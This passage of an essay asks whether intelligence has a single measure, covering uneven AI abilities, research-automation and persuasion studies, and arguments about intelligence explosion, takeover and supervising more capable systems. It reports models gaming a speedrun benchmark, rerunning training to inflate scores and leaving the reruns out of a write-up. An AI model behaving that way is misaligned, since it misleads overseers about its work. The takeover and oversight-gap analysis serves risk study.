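The result depends mostly on the assumption that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If usefulness were the average of the two, every split of effort would be equally useful and maximizing the index would do no harm. The model also assumes that effort always pays off at the same rate. If ability were instead the square root of effort, so that doubling an ability took four times the effort, the developer would put about 0.12 units into $y$, and the system would be roughly a sixth as useful as one built with an even split. Finally, the model assumes that nobody pays for usefulness directly. Customers who notice that a system is useless will stop buying it, although they may take a while to notice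 if $y$ is hard to judge.

Transfer between abilities would weaken this result. If each unit of effort on one ability also raised the other by half a point, putting everything into $x$ would give 10 and 5, for a usefulness of 5, compared with 7.5 for an even split. If each unit raised both abilities by a full point, the split wouldn't matter. So the risk is small if the deep explanation of models' correlated scores is right and one underlying ability drives them all, but much larger if the contingent explanation is right and each ability has to be trained separately.

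### Research with and without a score

AI research is a good place to look for this kind of imbalance because only some of it has an obvious score. One task that does is training a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Fable 5 could beat the best existing solution, but also that it gamed the rules. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models another research task with quick feedback and no internet access. Some models did far better than others, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

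*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that directly tested whether models could invent a new technique for post-training, the further training that a language model gets after learning from a large body of text. The standard for comparison was a recent method, devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this method. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to beat a strong existing baseline.

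On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and with equal running times it achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. This could be a problem with the models' goals as well as their ability. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion, though both models acknowledged in the transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores.

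A computer could score the experiment's final result, so the experiment doesn't fit neatly into a contrast between scored and unscored work. The models lacked what it takes to reach that result, including good ideas and careful experiments. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match it, so having the right idea was not enough. However, a single invention is a narrow test, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

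In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the automatic score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

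The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and compiled complete papers, with almost no technical help. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents failed at judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats rather than trying a different approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

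Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them stricter. Anonymous reviewing has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If experts disagree that often about what good research is, developers will struggle to turn research quality into a training signal.

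The same gap appears in a milder form in ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. These models are plainly useful, unlike the system in the top row of the table, but none of them, not even the two leading the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

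Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker, because showing growth would require results from the same open-ended test on two or more dates. The three cite the rejected papers, which come from a study they all helped write. That study covers only one moment, though they plan to repeat it with newer models. Open-ended ability could be improving quickly but still falling further behind, or it could be catching up.

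### Dangerous abilities before protective ones

Persuasion is easy to score, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than AI after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

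AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, against the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (correlation 0.05).

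A developer who trained a model to change as many minds as possible might therefore get one that makes more claims, with little pressure for them to be true. Accuracy would be the neglected ability $y$. Persuasiveness and accuracy can go together. Some models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

The harm also depends on how long the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who stayed in a text conversation for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unwanted political message. The same skill can also do good. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and compared with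 a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

Skill at finding software flaws can also help both attackers and defenders, since each must find a flaw before exploiting or repairing it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the rates of public discovery in several fields. Discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, while discovery of better-optimised methods showed no dramatic change. Three months later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI companies may also have made discoveries that they kept private.

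Who gets access to a system first can matter as much as what it can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. This head start turned a dangerous ability into a protective one, although the model's capabilities stayed the same. A head start works only while defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can find them.

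Dangerous abilities don't all develop together either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as having high capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in improving AI itself. A single measure of how smart the models are would not have shown which of these three dangers to prepare for.

### Skill without learning

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, a system that knows a great deal but learns almost nothing would not be very intelligent. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. A person who loses the first few games will usually work out what went wrong and play better. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that models improved with experience.

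The same models had plenty of skill. In another Epoch AI benchmark, they rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and can work alone for weeks. The best model scored 56%. So a system can work productively for weeks and still not get better at a game by playing it.

Results from one board game can't show that models learn nothing in other settings, and newer models may do better. By September, GPT-6 Astra could work out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 while playing them. Picking up a game's rules is also learning, but it is different from improving at a hard game over repeated attempts.

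A system that learns poorly depends on whatever its developers thought to include in training. If a company's rules change, an employee adjusts within days, while the system may need reminding every time. But a system that doesn't learn while in use has a safety advantage, because it stays roughly as it was when people tested it. A fast learner could acquire a dangerous ability months after passing every test, so improving a system's ability to learn would make testing before release less informative.

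### The case for developing wisdom earlier

If AI is going to be strongest where success is easy to score, developers could put more work into what is hard to score. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has argued for years that philosophy should be a high priority. In a 2019 essay, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argues that using advanced AI well will require people, or their machines, to get hard philosophical questions right, including what is worth valuing and how to make decisions under deep uncertainty.

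Dai worries that AI could speed up engineering more than philosophy. For example, AI might make it easy to create billions of digital minds before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer. Faster engineering would then have made things worse, because people would have to decide sooner whether to create these minds, with no better understanding of the question. Slower engineering or faster philosophy would have helped.

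Philosophy is likely to lag because it has no answer key, experiments seldom settle its questions, and experts still disagree about questions that are more than two thousand years old. People can often recognise a good philosophical argument but can't say exactly how, which makes it hard to write a scoring rule. Dai therefore wants more work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is consistent with philosophy lagging but is only a single result.

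The psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, make a broader proposal in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, which first appeared in 2024. They describe wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that are too ambiguous, new or uncertain for ordinary calculation. It combines strategies for the problem itself, such as rules of thumb, with metacognition, or managing one's own thinking. Metacognition includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's points of view, and noticing when a strategy doesn't suit the situation. They think AI is weakest at metacognition, and that improving it would make systems more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

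The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found look a lot like failures of metacognition. The agents had adequate knowledge and technical skill, but they misjudged how much time and money they had, didn't see that they had too little evidence, and stayed with approaches that weren't working. These findings support the diagnosis by Johnson and colleagues, although they don't show that anyone knows how to train the missing ability.

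AI reviewers might help. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the same complaints as the human experts. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its reviews as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one or would reject everything. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that opinion too much weight. Training on such reviews would create another index, and a model could learn to get good reviews instead of doing better research.

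Good judgement can add to the risks of AI as well as reduce them. An agent that knew which research ideas to pursue and which to drop would be much better at AI research, including research that makes AI more dangerous. Automation of that research is now slow partly because AI has poor judgement, so developers who improved it might speed up the progress that Dai would like to slow relative to philosophy. The case for training good judgement in general is therefore weaker than the case for training abilities that mainly help people decide well, such as spotting a bad moral argument or admitting uncertainty.

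### Whether developers can choose the order

All of this assumes that developers can decide which abilities come first. A sceptic can point out that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, and that the same general training seems to improve most abilities together. On this view, developers can't make a system wiser without making it more capable in general, including at hacking, so they can choose only how fast to proceed.

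A general factor shows that models' abilities rise together, but not that they reach the levels that matter at the same time, or that nobody could shorten the delay between them. Children who are tall for their age might also have large vocabularies for their age, but it wouldn't follow that children learn to talk when they reach a certain height. Similarly, models' scores in hacking and philosophy could correlate perfectly even if every line of models became useful for hacking two years before it became useful for philosophy.

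Developers also choose which practice tasks to buy and which behaviour to reward after general training. Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding seems to have affected what its models are good at. Nobody knows whether the same effort would work for philosophy, because developers have had little commercial reason to try. The sceptic is probably right that nobody could build an excellent philosopher that couldn't write code, but for Dai's purposes it would be enough if extra work brought philosophical ability forward by a year.

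### The case for specialised systems

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that AI should specialize rather than aim for a balanced profile. They argue that even people are specialists, adapted to the tasks that mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program plays far better.

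Their alternative to artificial general intelligence is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task that people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. It wouldn't need to be good at all of them at once. The measure of progress would be how quickly it learns a new skill. Uneven abilities wouldn't count against a system, but slow learning would be a serious fault even if it already had many skills.

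Goldfeder and colleagues give two main reasons for specialising. Effort is limited, so a system that spends all of it on one task should do better at that task than one that spreads it over many. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which improving at one makes a system worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic advances in predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on that problem. They doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would be the best at either.

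Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, but these don't show a conflict between any two tasks that people care about. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, as many language tasks seem to.

In the model of divided effort, suppose that a single system splits ten units of effort evenly between two abilities. Each unit adds one point to the ability it is spent on and lowers the other by a fifth of a point. The system would reach 4 in both. Two specialists with five units each would reach 5 at their own tasks, so a team of the two would be more useful than the single system. Now suppose that each unit instead raises the other ability by half a point. The single system would reach 7.5 in both, while the specialists would still reach only 5 at their own tasks. Specialising is better when abilities interfere with each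 other, but worse when they help each other enough to outweigh any benefit from concentrating effort.

The specialists also have to work together. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design this coordination, but someone must still decide which specialist to consult and whether to trust its answer, which takes the kind of judgement missing from the rejected papers. An AI that specialises in proteins can safely lack that judgement if the people using it have enough, but if another AI system directs it, that system needs the judgement.

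Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, like Chollet's, depends on which tasks count. They limit the list to tasks with "utility", but don't say what utility is or who decides.

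## Which arguments about AI risk need a single measure of intelligence

Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI often start with a machine that is smarter than people. If intelligence has no single measure, those arguments may be confused, or they may only need rewording. We can find out which by replacing "intelligence" with the specific abilities each argument relies on and checking whether the premises are still plausible.

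### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of the activities at which it would surpass people. His reasoning doesn't depend on the other activities, so a machine that was better than anyone at designing AI could start the process even if it was bad at history.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns Good's idea into an explicit argument with three premises:

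1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades, and Chalmers allows that a disaster or a deliberate decision could prevent any of the steps. This version of the argument assumes a single scale of intelligence, and a ranking would not be enough because the third premise compares two distances on that scale.

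Chalmers then restates the argument using two capacities instead of intelligence. The first, $G$, amplifies itself, as skill at designing AI might. The second, $H$, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. The argument has three premises: people can build systems with more $G$ than they have, more $G$ always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with $G$, and large enough increases in $G$ bring increases in $H$. If all three are true, both capacities will grow far beyond human levels unless something intervenes.

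Chalmers states the proportionality condition precisely. Let $G'(a)$ be the highest level of $G$ that system $a$ can give to a system it builds. Whenever $a$ has more $G$ than $b$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose people can build a machine with 10% more design skill than they have. That machine can then build one with at least 10% more again, and after 49 generations design skill has grown more than a hundredfold.

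This version no longer needs an overall ranking of minds, but it still needs a scale for design skill, and the choice of scale can determine whether the condition holds. If four successive machines score 10, 20, 40 and 80, the score doubles each time and the condition is met. The logarithms of those scores are 1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, which rise by a smaller percentage each time, so the condition fails for the same four machines. Chalmers acknowledges the problem and restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about what counts as far beyond human. It would be safer to measure design skill by something with a true zero, such as how many years of human research a system can do in a year.

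### Whether other abilities would follow

An explosion in design skill alone would matter mainly to designers of AI. The last condition, which links $G$ to $H$, is therefore crucial. It is weaker than it sounds, because Chalmers requires only that $H$ pass any given level once $G$ is high enough. Here are two invented abilities that both start at 1.

| Design skill | Ability that rises slowly | Ability with a ceiling |
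|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 1.999999 |

The slowly rising ability meets the condition, although a thousandfold gain in design skill only quadruples it. The other ability does not meet the condition, because it never reaches 2. Persuasion may have a ceiling like this, since some people will not change their minds whatever anyone tells them.

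The positive correlations among AI models' benchmark scores give the condition some support. But if those correlations exist only because developers worked on many abilities at once, a machine that improved only its skill at designing AI would not become a better diplomat as a side effect.

Chalmers reasonably replies that design skill doesn't have to bring diplomatic skill with it, as long as it brings the ability to build a good diplomat. The correlation also only has to hold for some type of system that designers could build, not for every possible mind. This reply works best for abilities that designers can test. A brilliant AI designer could measure whether a new system writes faster code, but might not be able to tell whether it was wise. Chalmers, too, suspects that intelligence may correlate better with calculation than with wisdom.

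The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be human-centred and will distort what it measures. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still be enormously important. This answer is sound, and it applies to a list of separate abilities as well as to a single scale.

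### Whether growth would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He objects to the claim that it would keep growing at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement, a claim he thinks would need extraordinary evidence.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more labour and money. Chalmers considers a similar case where one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on. Design skill would then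 never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

An explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last but makes researchers three times as productive, improvements come faster and faster. As Thorstad notes, many models that predict an explosion already include falling research productivity. The outcome depends on whether AI would add research effort faster than the problems got harder.

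Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building factories and power stations may be the part they cannot speed up.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. This result depends partly on the scale used. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to supply measures that grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. It doesn't settle the matter, because developers' spending on computing has also grown very fast,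 and a task that takes people twice as long may not be twice as hard.

Replacing "intelligence" with "design skill" also reveals a weakness in Chalmers's case for proportionality. Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average human separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If the example is about design skill instead, the gap between Turing and an average person no longer looks small, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make.

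The argument for an intelligence explosion does not need a single measure of intelligence, and most of Thorstad's objections apply with or without one. AI now speeds up some AI research, though it still chooses badly among research ideas. Neither fact shows how long a process of AI improving AI could sustain itself.

### Takeover

The best-known argument that AI could end human control of the world comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In Thorstad's account, it has roughly this form:

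1. Self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent.
2. A superintelligent system could come to dominate the world.
3. Such a system might have almost any goal, and for most goals it would be useful to gain power.
4. So unless people take major precautions, AI may permanently disempower or destroy humanity.

"Superintelligent" covers many things in the second premise. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a more specific list, which Thorstad summarises as hacking, financial resources, coordination, social influence and the destructive capacity that comes with access to weapons. Money and weapons are not abilities, and a very able system might have neither.

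The risk also depends on whether takeover requires every ability on such a list or only one, and on whether the abilities rise together. Suppose there are five relevant abilities, and an AI system has a 50% chance of reaching a dangerous level in each. If the abilities are unrelated, the chance that it reaches that level in all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the chance that it does so in at least one is about 97%. If the abilities always rise together, both chances are 50%. A strong general factor therefore makes takeover more likely if it requires many abilities, but less likely if any one is enough.

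Thorstad argues that anyone who bases the case for AI risk on ordinary abilities instead of superintelligence has more to prove. Hacking and manipulation could cause financial disasters, but those are far less severe than the destruction of humanity, which even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments will also have more time to respond. These are good reasons to ask for a detailed account of how a takeover would happen, but they don't show that no such account is possible.

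### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the word "intelligence" hides the weakest step in the argument, the one from intelligence to power. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would then be the most intelligent people alive. By that standard, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person in history. If intelligence instead means the ability to handle abstract concepts, then "the physicists are not running the world," and the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

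Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate with someone. Trump's power, for example, comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doesn't think skill at those tasks correlates strongly with power.

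Patel thinks intelligence matters for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related distinction in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, and reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, notes that they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

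One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Leaders can owe a lot to intelligence without being the most intelligent people in their countries, just as basketball players owe a lot to height without being the tallest people in theirs. Charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter too, but an AI system could have some equivalent of each. Patel accepts that it could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

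Other replies concern the difference between one mind and many. People need institutions partly because different people have different skills. A commenter in the discussion *Slightly super persuasion will do* observes that the same person seldom has both the technical skill to work out how a social network promotes posts and the social skill to exploit that knowledge. Someone replying to Patel's essay on the EA Forum imagines thousands of cooperating copies of an AI with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's social instincts. Such an AI would itself be a group, and Patel agrees that groups can become powerful.

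Copying a system allows more work to be done but adds no new abilities, so a thousand copies of a bad negotiator would still negotiate badly. The reply therefore works only if a single system has both sets of skills, or if different systems cooperate well. Patel is right that skill at coding doesn't by itself bring authority, but people may hand over authority to AI because it is useful. People could also have lost control in a world where automated companies outcompete everyone.

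### Supervising a more capable system

The common argument that nobody can supervise a system smarter than they are has two premises: AI systems will become smarter than their supervisors, and supervisors cannot reliably judge the work of something smarter than themselves. The second premise is false as a general rule. A chess novice can see that a grandmaster has won. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

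The same novice could not tell whether the grandmaster's twelfth move was a mistake. The relevant gap is between how hard work is to do and how hard it is to check, and it varies by domain. Suppose we grade the difficulty of work in each domain from 0 to 100. A system might write correct proofs up to 95. People might write them only up to 60 but check them up to 100, using a program that tests each step. In long-range policy, the system might give sound advice up to 50 and the best human advisers up to 60, but nobody could reliably tell good advice from bad above 40.

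This system is far better than its supervisors at mathematics and worse than they are at policy, yet they could supervise all of its proofs but not all of its policy advice. Comparing their overall intelligence with the system's would not reveal this. Checking is sometimes much harder than doing. For example, it takes seconds to make a false claim about an obscure law and perhaps an hour to look up the law.

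The worry about supervision therefore still applies, but to particular kinds of work. It is most serious where mistakes stay hidden for years or where success has no agreed test. It can arise before AI is better than people overall, so someone who waits for AI to become smarter than its supervisors could miss the point at which the supervisors can no longer check its work.

### Levels of intelligence and kinds of goal

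The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom reasons that intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and that this skill doesn't determine which ends to pursue. If so, a more intelligent AI won't necessarily have better goals.

The orthogonality thesis is clearer when stated in terms of capability profiles rather than a "level" of intelligence, which suggests a position on a scale. The question is then whether a system with a given set of abilities, however uneven, could have almost any goal. Some combinations of abilities and goals are impossible. For example, a chess program cannot aim to preserve endangered languages, because it has no way of representing a language. The "almost" in the thesis allows for such cases, which become rarer as systems understand more of the world.

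Moral reasoning is the ability most likely to pose a problem for the thesis. Thorstad mentions the suggestion that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would challenge the thesis if AI also had suitable moral motivation. The motivation matters because a fraudster can understand exactly why stealing from a pensioner is wrong and use that knowledge to choose what to say. Some philosophers hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. They would reject the thesis for any profile that includes full moral understanding, but their reason doesn't depend on whether intelligence has one dimension or many.

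A profile also has to describe what a system could do if it tried. A grandmaster who wants to lose at chess will play like a beginner, so inferring ability from results requires an assumption about goals. If profiles are understood this way, the thesis needs no single measure. It is only a claim about what is possible, not about how likely any method of training is to produce a harmful goal.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

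Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they accept that intelligence has no single dimension. In an online supplement titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer "No." They also agree that more computing hardware won't always produce smarter AI, that gains in intelligence may not bring more power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus.

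Some people who argue that AI is dangerous deny that limits on AI, or the lack of a single measure of intelligence, would protect humanity. They argue that a limit on AI could be anywhere, and that there is no reason to expect it close to the human range, especially since biological brains have limitations that AI lacks. Humans reached the moon despite the many limits of their own intelligence. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. A superintelligence could likewise have weaknesses and still be far more capable than humans.

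Superintelligence could still be possible even if intelligence has many dimensions. Humans can decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests without beating chimpanzees at everything. They only need to be far ahead in the abilities that bring control, such as language, toolmaking and large-scale cooperation.

The comparison shows that such a gap is possible, but not that AI is on course to produce one. It also partly supports Patel, because a person alone in a forest has little power over a group of chimpanzees. People came to dominate the planet by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned. AI systems would have to do something similar, although copying what one system has learned to another is much faster than teaching a child.

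### Dangerous specialists

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could be far ahead of people in most of the ways that matter. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, doubted in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that an AI needs such broad abilities to be dangerous. Armstrong still thought that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry. But since 1956, AI had repeatedly succeeded at narrow tasks, such as chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, while expectations of general intelligence had failed. Armstrong suggested that a generalist might always be hopelessly inferior to specialists. That history is much weaker evidence now that one language model can write code, translate and answer medical questions.

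Armstrong's model of a dangerous specialist has held up better. Armstrong rates each AI from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, then multiplies the three scores to get its power. Armstrong supposes that the following three systems take equal effort to build.

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
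| Extreme specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The extreme specialist is the most powerful because Armstrong assumes that the same effort gives it 110 points in total instead of 30. If the total were fixed at 30, the generalist would be the most powerful, because multiplying the scores favours balance. Armstrong also assumes that specialists are hard to combine. A social specialist and a spatial one together would score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either has alone.

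These numbers are guesses, but they show that a system could have the bare minimum of most abilities, an overwhelming advantage in one, and more power than any generalist that developers could afford to build. In the comments on the essay, one reader compared this extreme specialist to a dictator who is very good at taking power but stupid about what to do with it. The reader added that a completely narrow tool becomes this kind of system when a person uses it, because the person supplies the missing abilities.

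Armstrong told a critic that a general intelligence can search through many ways of taking over, while a narrow one has a single approach that has to work. The critic answered that the less powerful system could still be powerful enough to kill everyone. Both are right, but the critic's point matters more for deciding what to prepare for. Doubts about general intelligence are a reason to worry less about general systems and more about narrow ones, so they don't lower an estimate of the total risk by much.

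### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about risk to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single, universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank very different systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that ranking them is impossible or meaningless. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful, so pluralists see no universal standard of navigation by which to judge the ant.

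When larger models improve steadily at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better pattern matching on tests that people chose. Pluralists like to quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists therefore worry most about a superintelligent agent and look for general ways to align it with human values. Pluralists worry about many separate harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and want a different remedy for each. On this account, research on supervising stronger systems with the help of weaker ones is realist, because it is based on the assumption that both carry out the same underlying process. But such supervision could also succeed simply because some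 work is easier to check than to do.

The paper draws its evidence from published arguments and doesn't test whether researchers' views of intelligence cause their views of risk. Several people fit the pattern badly. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is one quantity and are among those most worried about superintelligence. Chalmers doesn't need the idea of general intelligence to take an intelligence explosion seriously. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Chollet's puzzles as an example of realism, although Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal. The paper does allow for mixed positions, and its two views are best understood as the ends of a spectrum.

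They also point out that if strict pluralists count every successful way of coping with an environment as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, including how dangerous one system is to others. A pluralist can then accept any of the four arguments if it is restated in terms of design skill, persuasion or the ability to check a proof.

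A person's view of intelligence still affects how likely the premises seem. If an AI system became excellent at designing AI, a realist would expect skill at strategy and persuasion to follow soon, perhaps before anyone had tested for it. A pluralist would expect long delays between one ability and the next, and would want to measure each ability before deciding how worried to be.

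## Legal and company thresholds without a single measure

People who argue about AI risk can restate their arguments in terms of separate abilities without settling the details, but a law or company policy has to specify which facts about a model or its developer trigger certain duties, so that people know when it applies. Lawmakers and AI companies have tried three kinds of trigger: a rough proxy for overall capability, a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, and a definition of general intelligence or superintelligence.

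Two invented models help to compare these thresholds. Atlas writes reports, answers science questions and translates as well as the best models on the market, but it is no better than an ordinary graduate at hacking, weapons design or AI research. Picklock breaks into well-defended computer networks better than any team of experts and can do almost nothing else. Most people would want the law to treat Picklock as the greater risk.

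### Training compute

The usual proxy for overall capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For language models, a standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. If Atlas has 500 billion parameters and learned from 40 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If Picklock has 20 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24, a hundredth as many.

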